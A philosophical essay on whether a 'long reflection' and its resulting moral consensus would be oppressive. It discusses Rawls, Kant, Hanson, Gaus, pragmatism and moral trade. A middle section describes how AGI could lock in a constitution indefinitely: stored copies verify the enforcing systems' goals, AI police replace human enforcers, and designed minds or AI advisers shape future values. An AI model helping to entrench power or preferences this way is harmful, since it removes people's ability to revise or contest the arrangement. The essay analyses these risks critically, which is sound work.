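A long reflection would need some enforcement throughout, because one group could decide the matter for everyone by acting before the others had finished thinking. The agreement at the end might need less, because a civilization with advanced AI could fill itself with people who would never want to leave the agreement, a possibility Rawls didn't consider.

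### Keeping the question open

Space settlement shows the problem most clearly. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill estimates that the sun's energy output over minutes or hours could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light. Each could carry an AGI and the machines to build an industrial base on arrival. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever reaches them first could keep them indefinitely, which would leave little for the people still debating on Earth to decide.

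Goodwill alone would probably not prevent this. Suppose a thousand groups could launch such a fleet, and each has a one in a thousand chance of doing so in any century. The chance that nobody launches is about 37% over one century and about 1 in 22,000 over ten. So someone would have to stop the launches, but proponents have said little about who or how. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, which MichaelA quotes, includes the question of how humanity should implement a long reflection but doesn't answer it.

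Robin Hanson thinks stopping a few launches would be the easy part. In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, he argues that most irreversible change comes from many small choices that push in the same direction, without anyone deciding on the result. The decline of minority languages fits his description. Parents raise their children in the language that will get them better jobs, and within a few generations nobody speaks the old one. Reviving it would be possible but enormously expensive. To prevent changes like this for centuries, a government would have to tell parents which language to speak at home. Hanson concludes that a long reflection would require far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war, and that such coordination really would deserve the name "world government".

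Hanson also doubts that the reflection would ever end. People would grow used to a static world of moral debate, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. Felix Stocker, a critic Hanson quotes, asks why people who had managed ten thousand years of collective philosophy would want to stop. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restrictions on physical progress could make people less rational and less capable of moral progress, which would defeat the purpose of waiting.

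Ord had tried to avoid a world government of this kind. In a passage of *The Precipice* that Hanson quotes, he warned that a single point of control could lead to global totalitarianism or lock in bad values. He guessed that humanity could make itself safe from catastrophe with the "bare minimum" of binding international constraints. But he also wanted humanity to hold back during the reflection from bold steps it might not be able to reverse, such as genetically improving human biology or letting people adopt new biological forms. Preventing those steps would require inspecting fertility clinics as well as missile sites.

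In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion of Hanson's post, one defender suggests forbidding only changes that are irreversible in principle and allowing even those that are extremely hard to reverse. Someone replies that reversibility depends on how much sacrifice and coordination people will accept, and that if they accept enough, perhaps only extinction is irreversible.

It may be better to ask whether a change gives somebody the power to stop others from undoing it. The loss of a language doesn't, because people can revive it if they care enough, as they did with Hebrew. But a group holding ten thousand star systems could fight off anyone who wanted them back. By this standard, the reflection would have to prevent only a few kinds of act, such as seizing star systems or building an army of AI systems loyal to one faction, and ordinary life could go on changing. That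 answers much of Hanson's objection, though the people who finished the reflection might have drifted far from the values of those who began it.

Other commenters argue that even an endless reflection would be better than letting AI destroy humanity, and that people can live with little change because they did so for most of history. The second argument is weak. Stone Age people made the same tools for thousands of years because nobody had invented better ones, so nobody had to enforce the lack of change.

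A shorter reflection would be much easier to defend. One commenter proposes pausing the most powerful AI for some decades, while medicine and the economy keep improving more slowly. If superintelligent advisers later did centuries of thinking in a few years, a ban on settling space during that time would be more like an arms-control treaty than a freeze on civilization.

The people who set up the ban would still have to decide how it ends. If the restrictions expire unless a large majority renews them, a minority that wants to grab territory only has to block the renewal. If they continue unless a large majority ends them, Hanson's small group can veto ending them. A simple majority vote at fixed intervals would avoid both problems, but 51% of humanity could open the stars to settlement over the objections of the other 49%, and nobody could reverse that vote.

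### Kant's warning about a world state

Kant gave the classic warning about world government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* calls it the tyranny argument, which holds that a world government could become a tyranny nobody can escape, and that resisting it might mean endless civil war. In his *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant wrote that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that a single power that absorbed all the others would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy.

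In a note to the 1987 essay, Rawls accepted Kant's view that a world state would be either an oppressive autocracy or constantly disturbed by civil wars. He proposed to look instead for principles to regulate a confederation of states. So he had two separate reasons to distrust an enforced reflection. It might impose a doctrine, and it might need a world state, which he thought could not be free whatever its citizens believed.

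Scholars disagree about what Kant was rejecting. Pauline Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), argues that he opposed forcing states into a world federation but kept a voluntary one as his ideal. Citizens of an existing state already live under their own laws, and a stronger state that imposes its laws on them takes that self-government away, even if its intentions are good. Kleingeld says Rawls used Kant as a shortcut to avoid discussing whether a federal world government would be desirable.

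Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, replies that many decent states began in violence, so whether a state is despotic depends on how it governs now. On his reading, Kant thought any world state would be in greater danger of despotism than an ordinary state, for two reasons. First, its business would be too remote from most people's lives to keep them interested in public debate. Second, its rulers would lose one of their main reasons to leave people free. A state at risk of war needs commerce and industry, which need freedom, but a world state would have no foreign rivals.

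AI could make the danger worse than Kant imagined. He expected an overgrown state to fall apart because its laws would lose their force, but AI police could enforce the same law equally well on every continent. If AI systems also ran the economy, the rulers wouldn't need free merchants. The despotism might then never collapse into anarchy.

On Kleingeld's reading, Kant hoped that people would gradually agree on principles such as rights and republican government, and that states would then join a federation willingly. In the long reflection that Ord and MacAskill proposed, humanity makes itself secure first and looks for agreement afterwards. Humanity would therefore have to set up its enforcer while people still disagreed about what the enforcer should do.

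Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that if AI progress is fast and concentrated enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, without countries ever agreeing to one by treaty. It recommends that a coalition of democracies run the project under a temporary arrangement that members must renegotiate after a fixed number of years. The time limit is a sensible precaution against Hanson's endless regime. Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, but they would have no votes.

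The note defends leaving people out of the coalition partly on numerical grounds. Moving from one ruler to a coalition representing a hundred million people increases the number represented by eight orders of magnitude, while including all eight billion adds only one or two more. But whole religions and moral traditions could be largely missing from the coalition, and a reflection on what is valuable ought to include their views. On Kleingeld's reading of Kant, the coalition would also have no right to impose its terms on everyone else.

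### Restraining acts and punishing beliefs

Even a powerful enforcer need not be oppressive in Rawls's sense. Every state coerces people, but his charge of oppression concerns coercion that keeps them in a shared doctrine. A ban on launching settlement ships would apply equally to people who think settling the stars is a sacred duty and people who think it would be a crime, and both could go on saying so. Kant thought a good constitution could govern even a race of intelligent devils by setting their selfish aims against one another until they behaved as if they had none, which would not require changing what they believed.

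The distinction is harder to apply when a ban seriously harms the people who disagree with it. In the forum discussion, one commenter doubts that any government could pay for research on Alzheimer's disease and also forbid every treatment that would let people live past 120, until humanity had decided whether it wanted a society without ageing. If ten billion people lived for 100 years each, 100 million would die every year, or a trillion over a reflection of ten thousand years. A woman of 119 who thinks that death is the greatest evil would be free to publish her opinion, but she would die because of a law based on the judgment that waiting is worth the deaths. This is a strong reason to forbid few acts and keep the reflection short.

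Some speech also comes close to action, such as a detailed design for a settlement ship or a sermon that tells believers to build one. An authority that reads everyone's messages to find weapons can also find heretics. MacAskill notes that surveillance set up against dangers such as biological weapons could also protect the position of people in power, and he lists "highly persuasive new ideologies" among the things they might fear during a rapid AI transition.

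We can test such a system by looking at what happens to someone who campaigns against it. If she can publish, organise and get the ban repealed by winning votes, she is living under an ordinary law she dislikes. If officials treat her campaign as the first stage of an illegal launch, they are punishing her for what she believes.

### How AI could keep an agreement in place

Suppose the reflection ends with nearly everyone agreeing on what is valuable. In the past, such an agreement would have faded as its founders died and their children thought differently, or as rivals and new technologies upset the existing order. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in "AGI and Lock-in" that AGI could make some values or institutions last almost indefinitely. MacAskill summarizes their argument in Forethought's essay.

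In MacAskill's version, a dominant power writes a constitution, trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce it, and gives the AGI authority over the AI systems that serve as police and army. The power stores copies of the original AGI in several places. As the working systems learn and change, the power reloads the original to check that they still have the same goal. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what they meant. Two rival powers could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way if each could verify what the other's AI systems were loyal to.

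Copying makes accidental loss very unlikely. Suppose a stored copy has a 1% chance of failing in any year. A single copy would last about a century on average. With fifteen copies and a yearly check that repairs any copy that differs from the majority, the original would disappear only if at least eight failed in the same year. If the failures were independent, that would happen about once in 1.7 trillion years. But a mistake in the original would be in all fifteen copies, and the yearly check would preserve it.

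MacAskill adds that the founders might not have to die. Digital minds could run indefinitely, and medicine might stop ageing. He imagines Stalin copying his own mind until every member of the Politburo, the police and the army was Stalin. Other sources of upheaval might disappear too, for example if one power had no rivals or if scientists had already made every important discovery.

None of this has to be available at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which leaders who can secure their power for ten years use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty. This works only if the risk of losing power keeps falling. If a regime has a 10% chance of losing power in its first period and halves that risk in each later one, its chance of never losing power is about 81%. If the risk stays at 10% per period, the regime has only a 35% chance of surviving ten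 periods and will almost certainly fall eventually.

Several of the assumptions are uncertain. Developers would have to know how to give an AGI a complicated goal reliably, and their present methods for aligning AI are imperfect. The constitution would also have to work in situations its drafters never imagined, where even perfect loyalty to their intentions may not settle what to do, because they had none for the case. *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, counts lock-in among the weakest points in the blog's own argument that this century is unusually important, and calls the blog's earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

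Nearly every institution in history has also changed or collapsed. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and still comes to rest in one slot. His comparison shows that past upheaval doesn't guarantee future upheaval, but it doesn't show that civilization is slowing down, and he isn't confident that it is. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future might be, mostly from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

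If the system did work, it would fit Rawls's charge very well. Even if the original agreement had been completely free, everyone alive might later reject the constitution and still be unable to change it, because the police would obey a text that their ancestors had agreed on.

### Minds that already agree

A regime might not need such police if it could decide what kind of people exist. MacAskill thinks that people in a future dictatorship would more likely support the regime sincerely, because someone had designed them to, than secretly hate it, as readers of dystopian novels imagine. He expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. In the earlier model of people leaving and rejoining a doctrine, designing people's preferences would bring the rate of leaving close to zero without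 punishing anyone.

A civilization could get nearly the same result by choosing which minds to create, without altering any of them. Suppose 80% of possible children would grow up to accept the doctrine, and a test can predict with 95% accuracy whether a given child will. If parents have only the children it predicts will accept the doctrine, about 1.3% of the next generation will be dissenters instead of 20%.

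It is hard to say whom this wrongs. The children who fail the test never exist, so they have no complaint. Those who pass could not have started life differently, because with different selection they wouldn't have been born. Parfit called this kind of puzzle the non-identity problem.

Defenders can also say that such methods are no worse than upbringing. Nobody chooses her own upbringing either, and it isn't obvious that leaving her character to chance respects her freedom more than designing it carefully would. Parents try to make their children honest and kind, and we would think badly of a parent who left it to luck. If designers can give a child a strong aversion to cruelty, it would be strange to call that oppression.

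This is a good defence of giving a mind its *starting* values, but it doesn't justify taking away the mind's ability to reconsider them, because hearing the other side later can't make up for a one-sided start if the designers made the mind immune to persuasion. All minds have some convictions that are very hard to shift, so the difference is a matter of degree, but a designer could make convictions much harder to shift than any parent has.

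Parents disagree, so when one family teaches its children something false, the neighbours' children may notice. If one authority chose the starting values of a whole generation, everyone might have the same blind spot. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may need new minds that grow up "without putting too heavy a thumb on the scales". He recalls Max Planck's view that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them. A civilization that designed its children to agree would lose that source of correction, even if nobody intended to rule anyone.

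At the beginning, though, the victims would be visible. To keep the population uniform, the authorities would have to stop people from creating other kinds of minds. A couple who had a child who might grow up to disagree with them would be breaking the law, and so would an engineer who built an AI with doubts. The state would be using its power against them to preserve a shared doctrine, as Rawls described. After a few generations, perhaps nobody would want to break the law, and the system would look entirely peaceful. As with the Mormons and polygamy, that would be a lasting effect of early coercion.

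People might also lock in their own beliefs. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who alters his own mind so that no evidence can shake his faith, and communities that press their members to make an approved opinion permanent. The zealot makes this change freely, but Mill's argument against letting people sell themselves into slavery also applies to him, because he uses his freedom to give that freedom up. His later self will live, perhaps for centuries, with a belief he can no longer examine.

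AI advisers could have a milder version of the same effect if they raised each generation. An adviser that talked to a child every day from birth would know her better than her teachers do, and every other child might have the same adviser. Kant, in *Theory and Practice*, called a paternal government the greatest conceivable despotism, even under a benevolent ruler. He was writing about adults. Children need guidance, and a kind parent is not a despot. An AI that raised children would become a despot in Kant's sense if it kept deciding what was good for them after they grew up, or if it had brought them up never to want to decide for themselves.

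A civilization could test how much advisers determine people's moral views by giving some children, with their parents' consent, advisers from a different moral tradition and comparing the two groups' beliefs at forty. If nearly everyone held the view their adviser had started with, the civilization's agreement would reflect only its choice of adviser.

### An agreement that people can still change

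People who are sure they have found the right values have a reason to lock them in, because a civilization that stays open to better arguments could also be persuaded by worse ones. MacAskill himself acknowledges that leaving the future open might seem reckless if a fascist movement could take over later.

Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how well people correct their mistakes. Suppose a civilization is 90% confident that its doctrine is right. If it locks the doctrine in, it has a 90% chance of being right forever. If it stays open, let *a* be the chance in each generation that it abandons a correct view and *c* the chance that it corrects a mistaken one. In the long run, it will be right a fraction *c*/(*a* + *c*) of the time, which exceeds 90% only if *c* is more than nine times *a*. For a civilization that is 60% confident, *c* only has to be more than one and a half times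 *a*.

So on accuracy alone, staying open is better than locking in only if good arguments beat bad ones by a wide margin. If AI advisers can argue people into false conclusions as easily as true ones, *c* and *a* are equal, and anyone who is more than 50% confident would do better to lock in. That rule would be dangerous to follow, because people overestimate their own reliability. Most medieval bishops would have been well over 90% confident. MacAskill first proposed the long reflection because of such hidden errors, and in February 2026 he gave Wiblin the same reason for not locking in today's best guesses. The calculation also gives no value to people's freedom to change their minds, which most would want to keep even if they expected never to use it.

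An open agreement would still have to lock something in. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) lists both keeping many futures possible and making sure that nobody can easily overturn the structures that do so. If an AGI guarded the right to dissent, enforcement would stop people from making their doctrine permanent, but they could still hold it and argue for it. MacAskill also warns that a world that commits only to minimal moral norms could slide into a much more thorough lock-in, so even these protections should have a procedure for changing them.

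The AI systems that enforce the law would have to be loyal to that procedure and not to the doctrine. Suppose the constitution lets 60% of voters replace the official view of what is valuable if they vote for the change twice, ten years apart. When the second vote passes, those systems must carry it out even if every founder of the old consensus objects. Dissenters would also need AI advisers as capable as the majority's, and the right to have children and build AI systems that might share their doubts. Without that right, the majority could prevent new dissenters from being created without breaking a promise to tolerate existing ones.

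Finally, the majority would have to limit how far it acted on its agreement. If it turned every reachable galaxy into its idea of perfection, later generations could vote to change course but would have no galaxies left to use differently. A civilization that took revision seriously would leave a large part of the universe untouched for people who might later disagree, and it would have to defend that part against its own most enthusiastic members.

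## Could a civilization agree on less than a whole moral doctrine?

Rawls's charge of oppression applies to comprehensive doctrines, so a civilization might escape it by agreeing on something narrower. Its members could agree on just institutions and leave the meaning of life to each person. They could agree only on how to keep looking for moral answers, or they could give up on agreement and bargain instead. Each of these would still involve some coercion and lose some of the expected benefits of full convergence.

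### How a truce can become a consensus

Rawls's alternative was an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same just institutions for reasons drawn from their different doctrines. He thought it could start from a mere truce. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Where they tolerated each other, it was because neither side could win. Rawls described two stages through which their descendants might come to believe in toleration.

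In the first stage, the rivals agree that people should have certain rights, such as freedom of worship and the vote. They get used to compromise and to giving reasons the other side can follow. Rawls called the result a constitutional consensus. *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies* (Lohse, 2024) quotes his suggestion that many citizens accept their constitution's principles "without seeing any particular connection" to their other beliefs. They like what the principles do for them and the people they care about. If they later notice a conflict with their doctrine, they may well revise the doctrine and keep the principles.

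In the second stage, the agreement deepens and covers more. A religious party that wants a majority has to persuade people outside its church, so it develops ideas about justice that don't depend on its scriptures. People also find that a list of rights alone leaves too much out, because someone who is starving or can't read has little use for a vote.

The Catholic Church's history fits this account quite well. Catholics in the United States had lived under religious freedom for more than 170 years before the Second Vatican Council endorsed it in 1965, and an American Jesuit, John Courtney Murray, helped draft the declaration. But the change needed a long period in which nobody could impose a single faith. If one group gained a decisive lead in AI while toleration was still only a truce, it would have little reason to wait for attitudes to change.

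### How much do all reasonable people accept?

The philosopher Gerald Gaus doubted that an overlapping consensus would contain enough to govern with. In *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political*, he starts from Rawls's test of legitimacy, that the state may use its power only under a constitution whose essentials all free and equal citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse. A Catholic constitution fails this test because a reasonable Protestant can reject it. Gaus argues that Rawls's theory of justice also fails, because reasonable citizens can reject it too.

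Rawls admitted that reasonable citizens would disagree about which liberal theory of justice is best. According to Gaus, they agree only on three very abstract principles: people should have certain basic rights, these rights should usually take priority over the general good, and everyone should have the means to use them. He imagines a citizen who accepts all this and also believes that a just constitution protects private property and that people who contribute more deserve more. Most of her fellow citizens prefer Rawls's theory and adopt a constitution that permits socialism, which the legislature then introduces. Her view is as reasonable as theirs, so by Rawls's test the state has no right to impose this constitution on her.

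A defender could say that people will agree once they have lived under just institutions for long enough. Gaus replies that the state has to use its power in the meantime, and that agreement may never come. Rawls sometimes seems to ask only that a constitution be *a* reasonable one, which would solve the problem. But Mill's liberalism is reasonable too, so this weaker test would also let a majority govern by Mill's comprehensive doctrine, which Rawls wanted to rule out.

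Gaus's other example is closer to Rawls's worry about oppression. Rawls let citizens vote according to their comprehensive doctrines when no constitutional essential was at stake. Suppose a majority chooses state-run schools over vouchers for private ones because state schools will do more to make children into environmentalists. The majority is using state power to spread its doctrine, even though nobody bans the opposing view and the constitution remains liberal. After several such laws, the country could have much in common with one whose ruler chooses the schoolbooks.

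Gaus proposes that people who disagree about justice should submit their disputes to an impartial umpire, as Hobbes, Locke and Kant recommended. They don't have to think the umpire's decision is best, only that somebody has to decide and that the umpire tries to decide well. He also denies that every reasonable person should have a veto, because reasonable people often hold unreasonable beliefs. He describes an experiment in which people tried to guess the rule behind a series of numbers. One who had guessed wrong insisted, "I can't be wrong since my rule was correct for those numbers."

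Gaus shows that an overlapping consensus would not end coercion, but losing a vote about property is very different from having to profess a faith. His objection becomes more serious when the decision is irreversible. Everybody might agree that each person deserves a fair share of the reachable universe. Some would interpret this as equal shares for everyone alive today, others would reserve most of the universe for people not yet born, and others would say nobody may own a star. An umpire would have to enforce one of these views, and the losers could not reverse it at the next election.

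Under an overlapping consensus, then, the state would coerce both people who reject equal rights and reasonable people who lose disputes about what those rights require. Unlike a fully converged civilization, this one would have no shared view of what its future is for. It could protect everyone's freedom and still use most of its resources in ways that many of its members consider worthless.

### Simulating an overlapping consensus

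Since Rawls did not guarantee that an overlapping consensus would form, Lohse used a computer model to study what would make one possible. The model tests whether people *could* justify a shared political conception to themselves after reflection, but does not predict how they would come to believe it.

Each simulated citizen begins with random opinions on some of twelve everyday moral questions. The program then searches for a reflective equilibrium, adjusting the citizen's theory and opinions in turn until no small change improves the result. It rewards citizens mainly for explaining a lot with few principles, somewhat less for making their theory and opinions match, and a little for staying close to their original opinions. An earlier version compared every possible set of opinions, about 3.5 billion sets for twenty statements. Lohse lets citizens change only one statement at a time, because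 real people couldn't do much more.

The citizens can choose among four comprehensive doctrines. Each doctrine randomly supports, contradicts or ignores each everyday opinion. There is also one political conception of justice, and Lohse varied how the four doctrines relate to it. He tested 70 combinations, with 1,000 runs of each. On average, 34.7% of runs ended with the citizen accepting the political conception, but the combination made a large difference:

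| How the four doctrines relate to the political conception | Runs ending in acceptance |
|---|---|
| All four support it | 74.5% |
| Two support it and two contradict it | 37.6% |
| Two support it, one contradicts it and one is neutral | 33.8% |
| Two support it and two are neutral | 32.7% |
| All four are neutral | 0% |
| All four contradict it | 0% |

Rawls assumed that doctrines have to support the political conception, not just leave room for it. The results are consistent with this, since neutral doctrines did no better than hostile ones. But even when every doctrine supported the conception, about a quarter of runs ended without it. Many citizens ended up with a theory built from everyday judgments rather than a whole doctrine, so a doctrine's support for the conception may not have affected them.

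However, the result for neutral doctrines follows almost directly from the design. The simulated citizens start with no political opinions, so only a doctrine that implies the political conception can lead them to it. Real people often have firm views about fair trials or the vote without deriving them from a religion. Rawls's account of how a truce becomes a consensus depends on such people, who like their constitution for what it does. Lohse recognises this and suggests adding political opinions to the model next, with citizens of the same society sharing some of them.

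The model may also be too optimistic, because it includes only one political conception, whereas Gaus's citizens disagree about several. Nor can we infer from an acceptance rate of 74.5% how often a society would agree, because three-quarters of citizens might accept the conception in every society, or nearly everyone might in some and far fewer in others.

Most religions and philosophies offer little guidance on who should own distant galaxies. This could be a problem for an agreement about the far future, because followers of these doctrines would need some other reason to support a constitution for space. A general belief in fair shares might be enough, but few people have had to think about what fairness would require there.

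### Agreeing only on how to inquire

People who can't agree on what is valuable might still agree on how to find out. Pragmatists, who judge philosophical ideas by their practical results, disagree about how much such an agreement must include. The American pragmatist John Dewey (1859–1952) wanted it to include a lot. He called democracy a "way of life" that should shape families, schools, workplaces and churches as well as governments. Its aim was "growth," which roughly means people continually getting better at learning from experience and solving problems together.

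Talisse (2010) argues in *Saving Pragmatist Democratic Theory (from Itself)* that this ideal is itself a comprehensive doctrine. Dewey judged every kind of association by whether it promoted his idea of a flourishing life, and reasonable people can reject that idea. A government that redesigned society to promote growth would therefore be oppressive in Rawls's sense. Talisse compares Dewey's followers to Joe, a utilitarian who wants to give university graduates extra votes because this would produce the most happiness (quoted in Forstenzer 2017, *Deweyan Democracy, Robert Talisse, and the Fact of Reasonable Pluralism*). Even if Joe is right about the effects, he can't justify the policy to citizens who aren't utilitarians.

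Talisse prefers to start from Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), the founder of pragmatism, and from what it is to believe something. When we believe something, we take it to be true and take ourselves to be responding to reasons. Nobody can sincerely think, for example, "I believe that it's raining, but it's not." You also can't decide to believe that a stranger has exactly 27 dollars in his pocket, because you have no evidence for it.

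But we can't tell whether we are responding well unless we can hear objections, and for that we need free speech, open debate and protection for dissenters. Talisse concludes that anyone who has beliefs has a reason to support democracy, whatever they think about the good life. He says we also need courts, regular elections, schools that teach children how to weigh evidence, and enough redistribution to let poor people take part.

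The political theorist Matthew Festenstein objects that someone might accept a religious teacher's authority without asking for reasons. Talisse replies that such people are rare, and that most fundamentalists are eager to give their reasons. He is probably right, but a believer can care about truth and still doubt that open debate is the best way to reach it. She might think that a sacred text, or an AI with an excellent record, has proved more reliable than public opinion. She would then have reasons to defer to it, and those reasons wouldn't commit her to elections. Gaus's objection also applies to Talisse's list of institutions, because the more he adds to it, the more there is for reasonable people to reject, as when a libertarian who believes in evidence opposes redistribution.

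Forstenzer defends Dewey by using Rawls's own distinction between a full theory of the good, which tells people what to live for, and a thin one, which covers what they need whatever they live for. He interprets Dewey's idea of growth as the ability to solve problems intelligently. A solution is intelligent if the people who have the problem consider it resolved and if the solution doesn't make future problems harder to solve. Monks, merchants and revolutionaries all have problems, so Forstenzer thinks every reasonable citizen would want this ability. He treats Dewey's more controversial ideas, such as his plans for schools and factories, as proposals for people to try out.

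Talisse had answered a similar defence of Dewey by saying that it left nothing distinctively Deweyan, since Mill or Bertrand Russell could have accepted it too. That would hardly matter to a civilization looking for something everyone can support. A bigger difficulty is that even this thin version of growth isn't neutral. Amish parents who take their children out of school at fourteen are protecting a way of life, and they accept that the children will be less prepared for problems outside it. A government devoted to growth would have to overrule them or make an exception.

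In *A Call for Inclusion in the Pragmatic Justification of Democracy*, Deen (2009) takes a middle position. He accepts that Dewey's ideals can't justify democracy to people who don't share them, but notes that people use different arguments for different audiences. His example is the philosopher Cheryl Misak, who developed the argument from Peirce before Talisse did. Her first argument against laws banning homosexuality is that they are oppressive. She needs her second, that they stop the public from learning from gay people's experience, only for someone who rejects the first. On this view, people could have many moral reasons for protecting inquiry and keep Peirce's argument as a last resort.

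### Is the long reflection closer to Dewey or to Peirce?

The aim of the long reflection is closer to Peirce's view than to Dewey's. Peirce defined truth as the opinion that everyone who investigates is fated to agree on in the end, which is much like Ord's hope for an answer that people would still accept after a thousand years. Dewey expected no final answer. He thought that every solution led to new problems and that growth had no goal beyond more growth.

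But the long reflection would make demands closer to Dewey's than to Peirce's. Under Peirce's norms, a woman who wants to settle another star should listen to her critics, but she needn't stay at home until everyone has finished thinking, since she could go on considering objections during the voyage. To justify making her wait, proponents have to say that mistakes in space would be irreversible and that avoiding them matters more than what she loses by waiting. Many people would accept that if the wait were twenty years. If it were ten thousand, they would be accepting an at least partly comprehensive doctrine about how whole generations should live, one that ranks reflection above adventure and perhaps above curing old age.

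So a civilization could probably adopt a short period of reflection as a rule of inquiry, but a very long one would come to resemble Dewey's way of life. Either way, the state would coerce people who believe they already know the answer and want to act on it. If it followed Talisse, it would also coerce parents who don't want schools to teach their children to question everything. And people can agree completely about how to investigate and still never agree on what they have found. At some point they would have to decide what to do with the galaxies even without that agreement.

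### Trading instead of agreeing

Groups that never agree could still trade. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a millionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He owns a tiny share of the world's wealth, but he can buy most of the coins because their owners would rather have his money. People can trade for moral reasons in the same way. If Bob cares about litter and Annie cares about recycling, he can agree to start recycling if she stops littering, and both will think the world has improved.

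MacAskill and Moorhouse's largest example divides the universe between two moral views. In it, most people hold fairly ordinary values and would be satisfied with a wonderful society in the Milky Way. A minority are total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible and so have a use for every galaxy. The majority takes the Milky Way, and the utilitarians take all the other galaxies.

Suppose there are a billion reachable galaxies and the utilitarians have 10% of the power. If the two groups divided every galaxy in proportion to their power, the utilitarians would get 10% of what they want, and the majority would have to give up a tenth of the Milky Way. If they traded instead, the majority would keep the whole Milky Way and the utilitarians would get every other galaxy. Both groups would get nearly everything they want without changing their moral views.

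The trade works because the two groups want different things. If both want every galaxy, trade helps much less. Suppose half the power belongs to utilitarians who want to fill the universe with calm minds, and half to utilitarians who prefer excited ones. If they divide the galaxies equally, each group gets 50% of what it wants. They could do better with what MacAskill and Moorhouse call a hybrid good, such as a mind that feels both calm and excitement. If each group considered a galaxy of these minds 80% as good as a galaxy of the minds it prefers, both would rather fill the universe with them. If the figure were only 40%, both would do better to split the galaxies.

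Groups with very similar moral views may gain the least from trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two people who both think worship is what matters but worship different gods. Either could make a better bargain with an environmentalist than with the other worshipper, because no act of worship would satisfy both.

AI could make such bargains easier. People today often can't find a trading partner or trust one, but AI delegates could search through huge numbers of possible deals, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligence to make contracts that nobody can break. Such contracts would remove one of Rawls's worries about a truce, because the agreement would survive a change in the balance of power. But people born later would have to keep a bargain they never made.

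The outcome also depends on who has something to trade and when they trade it. If a few people hold all the power, most moral views will have nobody to bargain for them. If a world assembly decides by majority vote, the majority can ban whatever the minority values most. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that waiting could make some bargains harder. Many people today would probably give up any claim to distant galaxies in return for a long and comfortable life. Once they have that life, they may start to want galaxies too.

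### When bargaining turns into extortion

The same freedom to bargain lets people make threats. In Forethought's essay, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over some of his resources. If he refuses, the animals suffer. If he gives in, she uses his resources for things he thinks worthless. Either way, he is worse off than if she had never existed, which wouldn't be true of an ordinary trade.

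Even rare threats could ruin the result if people carried them out. Suppose groups use 1% of all resources to carry out threats, and a unit of resources can do a hundred times as much harm by creating suffering as it can do good by creating happiness. The other 99% would then produce 99 units of good against 100 units of harm, so an empty universe would have been slightly better. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that people with the right values may be the least willing to make threats, and could lose most of what they have to people who are more willing.

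MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that every group would accept a law against threats, which seems the obvious solution, or that such a law would last. Groups that expect to gain from extortion have a reason to oppose the law. It would also be hard to write, because Alice can say that she was going to build the cruel farms anyway and is merely offering not to in return for something. To tell whether she is lying, a court would have to know what she would have done if Bob hadn't cared. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that they haven't studied the problem closely, despite its importance.

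Trade needs less agreement than the other proposals, but its results would depend the most on who has power. Somebody would have to enforce the contracts and the original division of resources, including against people who thought their share unfair. Beings without a share would depend on others to buy their safety. For example, a minority that cared about the welfare of digital minds could pay other groups to treat them well, but only if it could afford to.

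How much value the civilization would lose by relying on trade instead of full convergence depends on which moral view is correct. If the correct view is easy to satisfy, the civilization might lose almost nothing. If that view has a use for every galaxy and its supporters control 1% of them, about 99% of the possible value could be lost. MacAskill and Moorhouse still think that trade between people who only partly converge is the most likely route to a mostly great future.

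Trade also moves Rawls's problem to other galaxies instead of solving it. Each galaxy the utilitarians receive will contain a society founded on a comprehensive doctrine, and some children born there will reject that doctrine. The nearest large galaxy to ours is about 2.5 million light years away, so a dissenter there could not simply move to the Milky Way. She would be free only if the utilitarians had to let her disagree at home, and the other groups would have had to demand that protection before trading the galaxies away.
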